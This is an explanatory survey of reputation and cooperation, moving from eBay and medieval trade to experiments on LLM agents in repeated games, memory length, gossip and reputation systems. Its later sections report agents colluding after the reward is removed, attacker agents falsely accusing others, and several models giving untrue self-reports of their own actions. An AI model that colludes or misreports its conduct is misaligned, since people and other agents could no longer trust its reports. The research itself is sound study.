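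People also quickly notice when a name carries no reputation. Milinski describes an experiment in which 20 groups of six players contributed to a common pot that the experimenters increased and shared out equally. Each player had two pseudonyms, only one of which also appeared in a helping game, where others could reward or punish its owner's contributions. Players contributed much more under that name. In a related experiment, contributions collapsed when the researchers announced that no more helping rounds would follow. Because players switched names on instruction, the first experiment is unusually clean evidence of deterrence, though it depends on people understanding what each name is worth to them.

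### What a good name is worth on eBay

A seller with many good reviews may also write better descriptions, answer questions faster and stock better goods, so comparing sellers' prices does not show what the reviews themselves are worth. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, solved this problem by having one person sell under several names. John Swanson, a postcard dealer and co-author, had a score above 2,000 with a single negative review. He opened seven new accounts, prepared pairs of similar lots, and randomly assigned one lot in each pair to his established account and the other to a new one. He gave all buyers the same service.

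In 198 pairs, the established name sold 63 per cent of its lots and the new names 56 per cent. Taking unsold lots into account, Resnick and colleagues estimate that buyers would pay 8.1 per cent more for lots sold under the established name, though the 95 per cent confidence interval just includes zero. The result fits the theory of free pseudonyms, in which newcomers have to accept worse terms.

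A premium of 8.1 per cent would deter cheating by a dealer who sells dozens of lots a week, but not by one who plans to leave. On a \$10 lot, the premium is about 80 cents. If a dealer took \$10, sent nothing and started again under a new name, the lost premium would cancel the gain after about 12 sales, or somewhat fewer if the new name also sold less often. The experiment measured how buyers of one dealer's cheap postcards responded to a seller's record. It did not test deterrence, because Swanson was equally honest under every name.

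The same researchers then gave some of the new accounts one or two negative reviews, complaining that the goods were not as described. Over 35 more pairs, this had no detectable effect on what buyers would pay. Yet such reviews do help predict later ones. In eBay data from 1999, sellers with 5 to 20 positive reviews and no neutral or negative ones received a neutral or negative review in 0.71 per cent of their next sales, compared with 2.5 per cent for those with exactly one. Buyers may not have seen the negative reviews, since eBay then showed only the net score on the auction page and they had to click for the details. Reviews that buyers do not notice cannot discipline a seller. The small sample may also have hidden an effect.

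### When everyone has five stars

Negative reviews are rare. Sellers in an earlier study of eBay received them only 1 per cent of the time, and slides by Filippas, Horton and Golden show that ratings on the home-rental site Airbnb are also overwhelmingly positive. High ratings alone do not prove that ratings are inflated, because bad hosts may have left or improved. Detecting inflation requires comparing ratings over time with another measure of satisfaction.

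Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022), in *Reputation Inflation*, found that average ratings had risen substantially in five online marketplaces. An earlier version, *Reputation in the Long-Run* (2017), attributes at least 35 to 45 per cent of the rise in one marketplace to raters lowering their standards, and some of the rest to greater satisfaction. The researchers attribute the lower standards to raters' reluctance to harm sellers. If most sellers have five stars, a seller with four will lose business, so a considerate buyer gives five, which makes four look even worse. Raters were candid when the marketplace introduced private feedback, but the new scores also started to inflate once it began publishing that feedback.

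Inflated scores can still be useful. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, fitted a model to eBay data and a survey, and calculated that a buyer who allows for the bias could identify a seller's type with more than 95 per cent probability after 25 transactions. The calculation does not show how much buyers learn in practice. Inflation is a greater problem for someone who compares old scores with new ones or applies a fixed cut-off such as 4.5 stars, as a simple purchasing program might. Whether agents that write reviews share the human reluctance to do harm will depend on how developers train and instruct them.

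### Letters and judges in medieval trade

Merchants kept track of reputations long before online markets existed. Bolton and colleagues cite the economic historian Avner Greif's work on the Maghribi, eleventh-century Mediterranean merchants who relied on overseas agents and wrote to each other about the agents' conduct. No member of their coalition would employ an agent who had cheated another member. If such an agent later traded on his own account, members who cheated him did not count as cheats. This rule was an explicit version of standing and protected members who punished cheats, whereas the students in the laboratory largely failed to protect those who punished.

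Letters work less well when there are many traders and they seldom meet. In *The role of institutions in the revival of trade* (1990), the economists Paul Milgrom, Douglass North and Barry Weingast modelled a private judge, the law merchant, whom they associate with the Champagne fairs. Before a deal, each trader can pay the judge a small fee to learn whether the other has an unpaid judgment. A trader who has paid the fee may appeal to the judge if the other cheats. The judge can award damages and records whether the cheat has paid, but cannot collect the money. Traders refuse to deal honestly with anyone who has an unpaid judgment or has not consulted the judge.

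With the running game's payoffs, a fee of 0.1 and damages of 2, an honest trader makes 1.9 per round, while one with an unpaid judgment makes 1. At δ = 0.8, a cheat who refuses to pay damages saves 2 now but loses 0.9 in each later round, an expected total of 3.6. The cheat therefore pays and keeps 3 − 2 = 1 before the fee, less than the 2 it would have made by trading honestly. The victim has a reason to complain as long as an appeal costs less than 2. Traders also have a reason to pay the fee that keeps the record-keeper in business, because they cannot appeal without consulting him.

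The judge needs to share only one fact about each trader, which the trader can clear by paying, so strangers do not have to interpret anyone's full history. The model shows that such an arrangement could have sustained trade, but not that it was why the fairs succeeded. It also assumes that the judge is honest, can establish who cheated, and can recognise a trader who returns.

### One person, many names

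Human experiments usually guarantee that reputations stay attached to their owners. Each student sat at one computer and played under names the researchers had assigned, so nobody could cheat and return as a newcomer, or open extra accounts to praise themselves. The results show what people do with reputations under that condition, but not that software agents' reputations will meet it.

On eBay, one person could already trade under several names. Swanson used eight, and no bidder told the researchers that they had noticed. To plant the negative reviews, the researchers bought lots from their own accounts under fictitious names, which is a small Sybil attack. Accounts were easy to open, but their records grew slowly. After twelve weeks, the seven new names had between 5 and 17 positive reviews each. An agent that sells small digital jobs could collect that many in an hour, so a market that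 worked tolerably well for people could fail for agents even if a new name cost the same.

People let old grievances fade without deciding to, but the operator of an AI agent has to decide how much history the agent sees and when a bad mark on its record expires. The people in these experiments also kept the money they won. A payoff of 3 in a prompt is only text to a language model, and any real money goes to an owner who may have no part in the agent's decision.

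## Experiments that vary the memory of AI agents

The students who saw no record of their past encounters could still remember the session as a whole. An AI agent has access only to the history in its prompt, so researchers can vary its memory far more completely than a person's.

### From no history to eighty rounds

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, varied the memory of agents built on seven open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The models ranged from Mistral-7B, with about 7 billion weights, to GPT-OSS-120B, with about 120 billion. Each model played four games against copies of itself for up to 500 rounds. Each agent's prompt showed the choices and payoffs from the last 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 rounds, and this number was called the history length. The prompt also included the probability of another round, 99 per cent, and an instruction to aim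 for a high total payoff in the long run. The agent wrote brief reasoning before making each choice. The researchers ran every combination of model, game and history length three times.

The Prisoner's Dilemma used the running game's payoffs multiplied by 100. In the Public Goods Game, each of three players keeps a point or puts it into a pot, which the experimenters multiply by 1.5 and share equally. Each contributed point therefore returns half a point to every player, including the contributor. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each claim between 2 and 5 points. Both receive the lower claim, but if the claims differ, the lower claimant gets 2 points more and the higher claimant 2 points less. Only a claim of 5 counted as cooperation, even though a player who claims 4 against a 5 gets 6. In the Trust Game, each player got 10 for mutual cooperation, 4 for mutual defection and up to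 20 for defecting against a cooperator.

With a continuation probability of 0.99, grim trigger can sustain cooperation in all four games if the agents can see the past. The table gives the percentage of cooperative choices, averaged across the seven models' published rates.

| Game | No history | 1 round | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 43 | 100 | 98 | 88 | 87 |
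| Traveler's Dilemma | 31 | 63 | 74 | 59 | 39 |
| Public Goods Game | 14 | 73 | 78 | 63 | 51 |
| Trust Game | 4 | 51 | 58 | 40 | 23 |

Without any history, agents rarely cooperated in the Trust Game, and six of the seven models contributed less than 12 per cent of the time in the Public Goods Game. But six of the seven cooperated in 36 to 82 per cent of Prisoner's Dilemmas, and Llama-3.3-70B claimed 5 in 96 per cent of its Traveler's Dilemmas. The low rates depended partly on having the models write out their reasoning. When Liu and colleagues asked for the choice alone, every model cooperated in at least 87 per cent of Prisoner's Dilemmas without a history. Stateless agents therefore don't always defect, even though they can't reward or punish anyone. If the researchers used their standard prompt here too, they also falsely told the agents that the other player would see their present choice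 in later rounds.

In all 28 combinations of model and game, agents cooperated more when they remembered two rounds than when they had no memory. Remembering one round usually raised cooperation too, but it could instead make agents defect persistently. In the Public Goods Game, Gemma-3-12B contributed 8 per cent of the time with no history, never with one round and 74 per cent of the time with two.

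Longer histories then reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations, by the researchers' count. The most striking drop was GPT-OSS-20B's in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where its cooperation rate was 92.1 per cent with two rounds of history, 84.9 per cent with three, 36.2 per cent with five and 20.6 per cent with eighty. But five of the other six models almost always cooperated in that game at every history length from 1 to 80, and the sixth, Mistral-7B, fell from 97 per cent at length 2 to 85 per cent at length 80. The large losses were mostly in the other three games. In the Trust Game, Gemma-3-12B's average payoff per round fell from 8.59 with two rounds to 5.19 with eighty, not much more than the 4 it would have got from constant mutual defection.

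Liu and colleagues call the 18 combinations "cursed" and the other ten "immune", saying that cooperation in those ten stayed at 95 per cent or above. Both labels are loose. At memory lengths of 2 or more, nine of the ten meet that standard, but Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in the Trust Game dipped to 90 per cent before recovering. The cursed group includes both GPT-OSS-120B in the Trust Game, where cooperation fell from 92.7 to 7.3 per cent, and Mistral-7B in the same game, where it fell only from 37.8 to 34.8 per cent. A model can also be cursed in one game and immune in another, as GPT-OSS-120B cooperated perfectly in the Prisoner's Dilemma whether it saw one round or eighty.

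The curse appears mainly when long memory is compared with short memory. Only five of the 28 combinations showed less cooperation when agents saw eighty rounds than when they saw none. An operator would usually get more cooperation by showing agents eighty rounds than by showing them none, and more still by showing only the last two.

### Why a longer record can do harm

In theory, a longer memory does not prevent cooperation, because an agent that sees eighty rounds can ignore all but the last two. But constant defection is also an equilibrium, and which equilibrium the agents reach depends on how they react to the past. Suppose that two agents intend to cooperate but each defects by accident in 1 per cent of rounds, and that each refuses to cooperate while it can see any defection. A record of two rounds contains four choices and has a 96 per cent chance (0.99⁴) of containing no defections.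 For a record of eighty rounds, which contains 160 choices, the chance is only 20 per cent. Each refusal then adds another defection to the record. An agent with a short memory soon stops seeing an old defection, which has the same effect as forgiving it.

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4 always defected after the other player defected once, as the grim trigger strategy prescribes.

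A longer history also makes a longer prompt, and models might handle long prompts badly. To separate the two explanations, Liu and colleagues kept the history at eighty rounds in the Trust Game but replaced the oldest 78 with invented rounds in which both players had cooperated. The table compares the results with those for real histories of two and eighty rounds, in per cent.

| Model | 2 real rounds | 80 real rounds | 78 invented rounds, then 2 real |
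|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 51 | 10 | 84 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 29 | 3 | 36 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 51 | 7 | 97 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 45 | 2 | 88 |
| Mistral-7B | 38 | 35 | 45 |

Prompt length therefore can't explain the collapse. All five models cooperated more with the long, mostly invented record than with a short real one, so a long memory helps when it is full of cooperation. The effect faded as the researchers included more of the real history. With forty real rounds, Llama-4-Scout-17B's cooperation rate was back down to 12 per cent. In a variant for the Traveler's Dilemma, the invented rounds included mutual defection as well as mutual cooperation. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 3 per cent of the time in this variant, compared with 42 per cent when the invented rounds were all cooperative. Both Llama models stayed close to 100 per cent either way.

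The agents may still have been right to react to the real record, because the invented one gave them a false reason to trust their partner. That trust did no harm between two copies of the same model, but it would be a serious mistake with a partner that really had defected for 78 rounds.

Long memory seems to preserve whatever pattern the agents have settled into, good or bad. In *Sticky Collusion* (2026), which used a much newer model, GPT-6-Luna, the researchers silently stopped rewarding agents for colluding. In the next five episodes, agents with their full history still colluded 68 per cent of the time, averaged over five different histories. Agents that remembered only the last two episodes stopped colluding at once.

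### Forgetful and long-memory agents together

When both agents have the same memory, it is hard to tell which one is responsible for a breakdown in cooperation. Liu and colleagues therefore paired an agent that saw two rounds of history with one that saw eighty in the Trust Game. The two agents shared the same history and differed only in how much of it they could see. In all five models tested, the agent with the longer memory cooperated less, by 10 to 28 percentage points. With Gemma-3-12B, the long-memory agent cooperated 18 per cent of the time and the short-memory agent 38 per cent. Two short-memory copies of Gemma cooperated 51 per cent of the time, so the short-memory agent also cooperated less when its partner had a long memory.

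The researchers conclude from a similar test with three players that even one long-memory agent spreads distrust through a group, but their results for the Public Goods Game support this only for some models. Among GPT-OSS-20B agents, contributions fell from 47 per cent to 28 per cent when one of the three players had a long memory, and to 16 per cent when two did. Among Llama-4-Scout-17B agents, contributions rose from 83 per cent to 89 and then 90 per cent over the same steps, and fell to 46 per cent only when all three had long memories.

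Three runs per condition are also too few for exact comparisons, so the direction of the large effects is much better established than their size. For three long-memory GPT-OSS-20B agents, the paper gives a contribution rate of 5 per cent in one table and 21 per cent in another. In the Traveler's Dilemma with forty visible rounds, GPT-OSS-120B agents cooperated 34 per cent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 47 points. With only three runs, this means that the agents cooperated almost throughout one run and hardly at all in the other two.

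### Reasoning about the past and the future

Liu and colleagues believe that long histories shift an agent's attention from what it could gain in future to what has gone wrong before. They first looked for this by counting words in about 378,000 texts of the agents' written reasoning. They classed words such as "long-term", "reputation" and "mutual benefit" as forward-looking, and words such as "pattern", "betray" and "risk" as backward-looking or fearful. At a history length of 80, forward-looking words made up 50 per cent of the total in the immune combinations and 34 per cent in the cursed ones.

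This is weak evidence of a cause, because an agent that is about to cooperate will naturally write more about mutual benefit, whatever led it to that choice. The word lists are also crude. An agent that notes a "pattern" of reliable cooperation is scored as backward-looking. A second count, of how word use changed as histories grew from 2 to 80 rounds, is more informative. The frequency of suspicious words hardly changed, while cooperative words became less common in all five models analysed, by 57 per cent in GPT-OSS-20B.

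If reasoning about the past reduces cooperation, agents should cooperate more when they choose without writing out their reasoning first. With eighty rounds of history in view, removing the reasoning raised cooperation in 17 of the 28 combinations of model and game, lowered it in four and made no difference in seven. The largest change was in the Trust Game, where Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 7 per cent of the time when it reasoned first and 100 per cent when it did not, but the paper highlights only the game in which reasoning reduced each model's cooperation most.

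Written reasoning is not necessary for the decline either. When GPT-OSS-120B was asked only for its choice, its cooperation still fell from 91 per cent with two visible rounds of the Trust Game to 2 per cent with eighty. The GPT-OSS models normally reason before they answer, however, so asking for the choice alone may not have stopped them. Removing written reasoning does not reveal a natural inclination to cooperate. Gemma-3-12B, asked only for its choice in the Public Goods Game, contributed nothing at eight of the nine history lengths and 79 per cent of the time at the ninth, which was three rounds. No theory of cooperation predicts this pattern, which looks more like a reaction to the layout of the prompt.

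In the most direct test, Liu and colleagues trained a model to reason differently. They collected reasoning from Public Goods Games and selected 1,751 forward-looking passages, regardless of the choice that followed. They then fine-tuned Mistral-7B on these passages, that is, trained it further on this small, specialised set. At a history length of 80, its contributions rose from 50 to almost 100 per cent. It also cooperated more in the three games not in its training data: from 85 to 100 per cent in the Prisoner's Dilemma, from 35 to 100 in the Trust Game and from 17 to 96 in the Traveler's Dilemma.

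A modest amount of training can therefore prevent the decline. It is less clear whether foresight is the reason, because 98 per cent of the forward-looking passages ended in cooperation. The model could have learned to cooperate and to write the reasoning that goes with it. A comparison model trained on passages that ended in cooperation but did not look ahead would have helped to separate these explanations.

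The fine-tuned model also met only copies of itself. An agent that cooperates with everyone would get a perfect score in that test but be exploited by the first partner that defected. An older experiment, *Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024), shows this kind of exploitation. Three models played 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against a program that always defected. Llama 2 began to defect within about ten rounds. It kept defecting if it saw only the last ten rounds, but if it saw the whole history, it drifted back to cooperation and from about the fiftieth round let the program exploit it every time. The longer memory therefore made it more cooperative and left it worse off. The researchers suggest that it had a bias towards cooperation and made poor use of long prompts. The other two models, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5, behaved the same regardless of how much history they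 saw.

### How training changes the response to history

Before releasing a language model, developers normally train it in stages. They first train it to predict text, which produces a base model, then train it on examples of good answers, and after that on people's preferences or other reward signals. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with *The Memory Curse*, compared these stages in seven families of small open-weight models with at most 8 billion weights. Copies of each model played 200 rounds and saw either the last two rounds or the last forty.

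In the six games with a simple choice between cooperating and not, the longer history lowered cooperation by an average of 1 percentage point in the base models, 8 points after training on examples and 11 points after the final training stage. Cooperation fell in the further-trained models of all seven families, but rose slightly in five of the seven base models. The additional drop at the final stage was small enough to be due to chance.

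The base models' choices may not mean much, so this may not be good evidence that ordinary training turns cooperative models into retaliatory ones. In a three-player donation game with forty visible rounds, the base models helped 53 to 54 per cent of the time, whether the benefit to the others was 2.4 times the cost of helping or only 1.1 times. Those rates are close to chance, and an agent choosing at random wouldn't respond to a longer history either. Cooperation did fall by 6 to 8 points in two base models, so at least some of them responded to the history. Models from later training stages helped only 9 to 16 per cent of the time in the same game. Together with the fine-tuning of Mistral-7B, these results show that the effect of a given history depends heavily on training, which can strengthen the decline in cooperation or remove it.

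### Cooperation with and without a future

A selfish agent cooperates only because it expects to meet its partner again, but a trained model might cooperate out of something like habit, whether or not it expects another meeting. Both motives produce the same behavior while the relationship lasts. To tell them apart, researchers have to vary whether the agents expect to meet again while keeping their past interactions the same.

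In one such test, *Coopshift* gave the models identical invented histories and told them either that this was the last round or that another would follow with a probability of 99 per cent. In the donation game, the models helped 61 per cent of the time in the last round and 64 per cent when another was likely. In the Public Goods Game, the average difference was less than a point. Two games showed a clear effect, but in opposite directions. Models sharing a common resource held back 59 per cent of the time when they expected to continue and 44 per cent when they did not. In the Traveler's Dilemma, the models cooperated less when they expected another round, and their average claim fell from 53 to 41 on a scale from 0 (the lowest claim allowed) to 100 (the highest). People in the pooled laboratory data also responded weakly to the prospect of future rounds at first, but much more strongly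 with practice.

In other experiments, the prospect of future rounds had little effect on cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues report that cooperation under repeated play did not depend on the continuation probability or the number of visible rounds, and they cite the same finding from Fontana and colleagues and from a 2026 study by Pal and colleagues. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) reviews an experiment in which language models cooperated at high rates, mostly by playing tit-for-tat or cooperating unconditionally, but hardly responded to the continuation probability or the reward for cooperating.

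The models respond to past play even when it can no longer matter strategically. *Coopshift* showed models real records of earlier play in a Public Goods Game, and their contributions in a declared last round fell by 12 to 16 points on average, although the effect varied greatly between model families. A selfish agent would contribute nothing in that round with or without the record, so the models seem to have been reciprocating the treatment they saw in it.

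A game with a known last round gives a sharper test. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. In most games, the prompt stated that there would be ten rounds and included the full history of play. The average cooperation rate ranged from 1.5 per cent for OpenAI's small GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows how three models behaved over the ten rounds.

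| Model | First round | Before the last round | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99–100% | Gradual decline | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | Above 54% through round nine | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | Below 3% | Below 3% | Below 3% |

Gemini 3 Pro clearly took the ending into account, but it did not carry backward induction all the way through and defect from the start. Many people play fixed-length games similarly. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in most last rounds. Affonso suggests that its training may have made cooperation a goal in itself, but acknowledges that the model may just not have been inclined to work backwards from the end.

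Either way, its cooperation was far from unconditional. Over all rounds, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8 per cent of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5 per cent of the time after a defection. If its opponents cooperated in 59 per cent of the ninth rounds, that rule alone would produce a rate of 57 per cent in the tenth:

0.928 × 0.59 + 0.045 × 0.41 ≈ 0.57.

Its behaviour is therefore consistent with that of a reciprocator that follows the same rule to the end, regardless of whether more rounds will follow. Such an agent does not need the prospect of future rounds to reciprocate, but it does need a record of what its partner did in past ones.

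The ranking of the 25 models is less reliable than the patterns within each of them. Nine of the most capable models, including Claude Opus 4.6, played only against fixed programs such as tit-for-tat, playing each program once in each game. The other 16, including GPT-5 Nano, also played against one another. How often a reciprocating model cooperates depends on its opponents, so part of the gap between 1.5 and 71.5 per cent may come from this difference.

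A model's behaviour in one experiment can also fail to predict its behaviour in another. In Liu and colleagues' games, Llama-3.3-70B was among the most cooperative models, with nearly perfect cooperation rates in three of the four games. In Affonso's games, it cooperated only 14 per cent of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 22 per cent of the time after a defection. The known ending of Affonso's games might explain the low rates, but the opponents, prompts and mix of games also differed.

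### Strategies written in advance

Models can also write a complete strategy before play begins instead of choosing round by round. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) asked four models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the Prisoner's Dilemma, then turned the strategies into programs. The programs competed in a simulated population of 12 agents, where successful types spread until one took over. When the population began with four agents of each type, cooperative strategies won most often in ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompting style.

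The models wrote each type of strategy on request, so the experiment measures how well the strategies perform, not which type a model would choose. It does show how much cooperation depends on an accurate record. When each choice had a 10 per cent chance of being reversed, aggressive strategies won more often in all 12 combinations. With the basic prompt, their share of victories rose from 2 to 24 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 2 to 14 per cent for GPT-5.4 Mini. When eight of the 12 agents started out aggressive and choices could be reversed, aggressive strategies took over in 52 to 77 per cent of runs, compared with the 67 per cent expected by chance.

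A model's disposition can change whenever its developer releases a new version, whereas a written strategy stays the same until someone rewrites it. Affonso found that cooperation fell from 50.3 per cent in GPT-4o Mini to 6.3 per cent in GPT-5 Mini, but rose from 8.3 per cent in Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 per cent in Gemini 3 Flash. An operator who upgrades the model behind an established agent may therefore turn a reliable reciprocator into an agent that almost always defects, even if it keeps its name, notes and partners.

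## Experiments that give AI agents reputations and gossip

In the memory experiments, agents saw only what had happened in their own games. Reputation experiments pair strangers and let each learn something about the other's past. Researchers can then test whether agents are more willing to help strangers with good records, and whether agents behave better because future partners will see their records too.

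### Ten generations of donors

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had 12 agents built on the same model play a donation game. Each agent started with 10 units. In each of 12 rounds, half of the agents were donors. Each donor could give any part of its holdings to a recipient, which received twice that amount. The roles alternated, no pair met twice, and the agents did not know how many rounds there would be.

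Before deciding, a donor saw what share of A's holdings the recipient (A) had given in its last turn as donor. The donor also saw what share A's recipient in that turn (B) had given in the round before, and so on for up to three steps. This is just enough to tell whether A had been mean to a generous agent or to a mean one, the distinction that rules such as standing depend on.

Each agent wrote a one-sentence strategy before play. After the game, the six richest agents survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Each run lasted ten generations, and the researchers did five runs for each model.

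Agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous over the generations and those built on GPT-4o became less so, while those built on Gemini 1.5 Flash showed no steady trend. Charts in a shorter version of the paper (Vallinder and Hughes, 2025) show average final holdings in the thousands for Claude, the hundreds for Gemini and the tens for GPT-4o. The agents differed less in how they behaved than these totals suggest, because gifts compound. If every donor always gave 20 per cent of its holdings, the average agent would finish with about 37 units, compared with about 390 at 50 per cent and about 5,400 at 80 per cent.

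Two of the five Claude populations developed little cooperation. Their first generations had given 44 and 47 per cent on average, compared with 50, 53 and 54 per cent in the other three. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a population slides into mutual defection if its initial generosity is below some threshold. Five runs are too few to establish this, but it would fit the theory, in which a good and a bad equilibrium both exist.

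When the researchers cut the trace to a single step, cooperation grew less in the Claude populations and not at all in the Gemini ones. In another variant, donors could give up some of their own holdings to destroy twice as much of the recipient's. Claude populations did somewhat better with this option. Gemini populations did much worse, because their agents used it in 14 per cent of encounters. Claude agents used it in only 0.06 per cent, so their gain must have come from the threat of punishment or from chance.

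These results do not show that any agent gave more to protect its record. Generous agents may have survived more often, and new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read. Vallinder and Hughes also report no runs that left out the trace. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* reports that a population of 50 GPT-4o agents kept cooperating over 100 generations of a different game, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, so GPT-4o is not always a poor cooperator.

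The traces in the donation game were accurate, and the agents did not choose what they contained. Vallinder and Hughes suggested letting recipients review donors as a next step. Later researchers let some agents write and spread their own judgements, and compared these agents with others that could not. They also removed the generations, so newcomers replacing defectors could no longer raise cooperation.

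### Agents that rate each other and cut ties

Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, built a system called RepuNet. (MAS stands for multi-agent system.) After agents A and B have dealt with each other, the system works as follows:

1. A writes a "peer reputation" for B, which consists of a short description and a score from −1 to 1. A revises it after every later encounter with B.
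2. A also updates its "self-reputation", its idea of how others see it.
3. If A is pleased or displeased with B, it may gossip about B to a third agent, C. C rates the gossip's credibility, taking into account A's reputation and how much earlier gossip it found unbelievable, and then revises its own view of B.
4. A decides whether to form or keep a tie to B, which makes future dealings possible. C may cut an existing tie to B because of the gossip, but cannot form a tie to an agent it has never met.

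A language model makes all these judgements in response to prompts, with no fixed formula for the scores.

Ren and colleagues tested groups of 20 GPT-4o mini agents in three scenarios. The first was a Prisoner's Dilemma. In the second, residents decided whether to join a voluntary scheme to save electricity, and could change their minds every five rounds after talking to others. In the third, a trustee proposed how to divide the proceeds of an investment. If the investor accepted, the money doubled, and the trustee could then keep or break the agreement. The table gives the percentage of cooperative outcomes in the last five rounds, averaged over five runs.

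| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Electricity scheme | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93 | 85 | 98 |
| Reputations without gossip | 90 | 81 | 96 |
| Gossip without reputations | 46 | 29 | 26 |
| Neither | 9 | 19 | 17 |

Written reputations account for most of the improvement. Adding gossip to them raised cooperation by only 2 to 4 points, about as much as the results varied between runs. Agents in a group of 20 may soon have enough experience of one another that gossip adds little. Ren and colleagues write that cooperation dropped below 20 per cent without reputations, but their table shows this only for agents that also had no gossip. They also ran the Prisoner's Dilemma with two other models, Qwen3 Plus and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Cooperation reached 95 per cent with RepuNet in both, compared with 10 and 25 per cent without it.

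In the electricity scheme, about 90 per cent of the gossip was positive, and the most discussed agents had the best reputations. Ren and colleagues contrast this with people, who they say prefer negative gossip. But the agents may not have had a preference, because 85 per cent of residents were taking part by the end and there was little bad conduct to report. A fair test would compare how often agents gossip after a good encounter and after a bad one.

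A more serious objection, from Zhu and colleagues, is that a system with built-in altruists does not show what self-interested agents would do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Ren and colleagues described ten of their 20 agents as self-interested and willing to gain at others' expense, and the other ten as altruistic and cooperative. The altruists cannot explain the whole result, since cooperation collapsed without RepuNet and rose far above 50 per cent with it, so many self-interested agents must have cooperated too. But the altruists may have supplied the early generosity that, if Vallinder and Hughes are right, a population needs to reach the good equilibrium.

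It is also unclear which kind of reputation mattered, because Ren and colleagues removed self-reputation and peer reputation together. Asking an agent to consider how others see it may improve its conduct even if no other agent acts on its reputation.

### Public gossip among self-interested agents

Zhu and colleagues gave every agent the goal of maximising its own long-run payoff. In their system, ALIGN, the recipient in each encounter writes a message about the donor in one of five tones: praising, neutral, mocking, complaining or critical. The message goes into a permanent log that all agents can read. Donors know this, and they read in the prompt that the message may affect how others treat them later.

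In the main experiment, nine agents played a donation game in which a donor who helped lost 1 and the recipient gained 5. The researchers told some groups that the game would continue indefinitely and others that it would last exactly 36 rounds. All groups stopped after 36 rounds, when every pair had met exactly once and each agent had been the donor four times. The table gives the percentage of donors that helped, averaged over five runs. Zhu and colleagues class the first four models as chat models and the last four as reasoning models, which are meant to work through a problem before answering.

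| Model | Endless game, no gossip | Endless game, gossip | Known ending, gossip |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning off | 0 | 94 | 0 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36 | 99 | 96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8 | 60 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 94 | 54 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning on | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 0 | 98 | 2 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0 | 73 | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0 | 69 | 0 |

Gossip increased cooperation in all eight models, and six of them never cooperated without it. When the agents knew when the interaction would end, nearly all cooperation disappeared in six models, although their agents could still gossip in the same way. This matches what Zhu and colleagues proved for selfish agents. The agents also responded to the future much more strongly than those in the memory experiments did.

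The prompts may account for part of the difference. They described the agents as far-sighted and rational, and in the main experiments they also explained how to find an equilibrium, including by backward induction in games of known length. Without this explanation, o4-mini and DeepSeek with reasoning still cooperated fully in the endless game. Zhu and colleagues report no such test for the game with a known ending, so it is unclear how many models would have worked backwards from the last round without the explanation.

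Results for the weaker models depend heavily on such details. When the researchers removed a step in which agents reflect on their experience, cooperation fell to zero in Kimi and Qwen but rose from 60 to 98 per cent in Gemini. Even with the standard prompts, Qwen's 69 per cent has a standard error of 24 percentage points.

ALIGN also worked in a simulated market like the earlier example of buying a translation. Six sellers chose between high and low quality, and six buyers could order a cheap standard product or an expensive customised one, or refuse to buy. With DeepSeek in reasoning mode, public reviews raised the share of high-quality goods from 11 to 99 per cent and the share of customised orders from 8 to 95 per cent. Reviews hardly changed quality among o4-mini sellers, who chose high quality 82 per cent of the time without them. GPT-4o Mini sellers chose it only 13 per cent of the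 time even with reviews.

### Defectors, liars and bare labels

Zhu and colleagues next added an agent that always defected and never sent messages. The others helped it less and less as reports of its conduct accumulated. But its silence made the test easier, because in theory the difficult case is a cheat that complains about agents that rightly refuse to help it.

A second test came closer to this case, with two attackers that always defected, praised each other and falsely accused everyone else. With most models, the regular agents still earned more on average than the attackers. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to agents comparing the public messages with their own experience. That defence would be weaker in a large population, where an agent has dealt with only a tiny share of the others.

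Regular agents sometimes sent false reports too. A Gemini agent praised a donor for cooperating after the donor had refused to help, and a Qwen agent publicly condemned a donor that had helped it. The researchers then let donors report their own actions alongside the recipients' messages. The table compares cooperation in the endless game with and without these self-reports, and gives the percentage of self-reports that were true.

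| Model | Cooperation without self-reports | Cooperation with self-reports | True self-reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning on | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| o4-mini | 98 | 94 | 97 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 99 | 92 | 91 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning off | 94 | 73 | 88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60 | 71 | 90 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 73 | 22 | 49 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94 | 15 | 15 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 69 | 0 | 36 |

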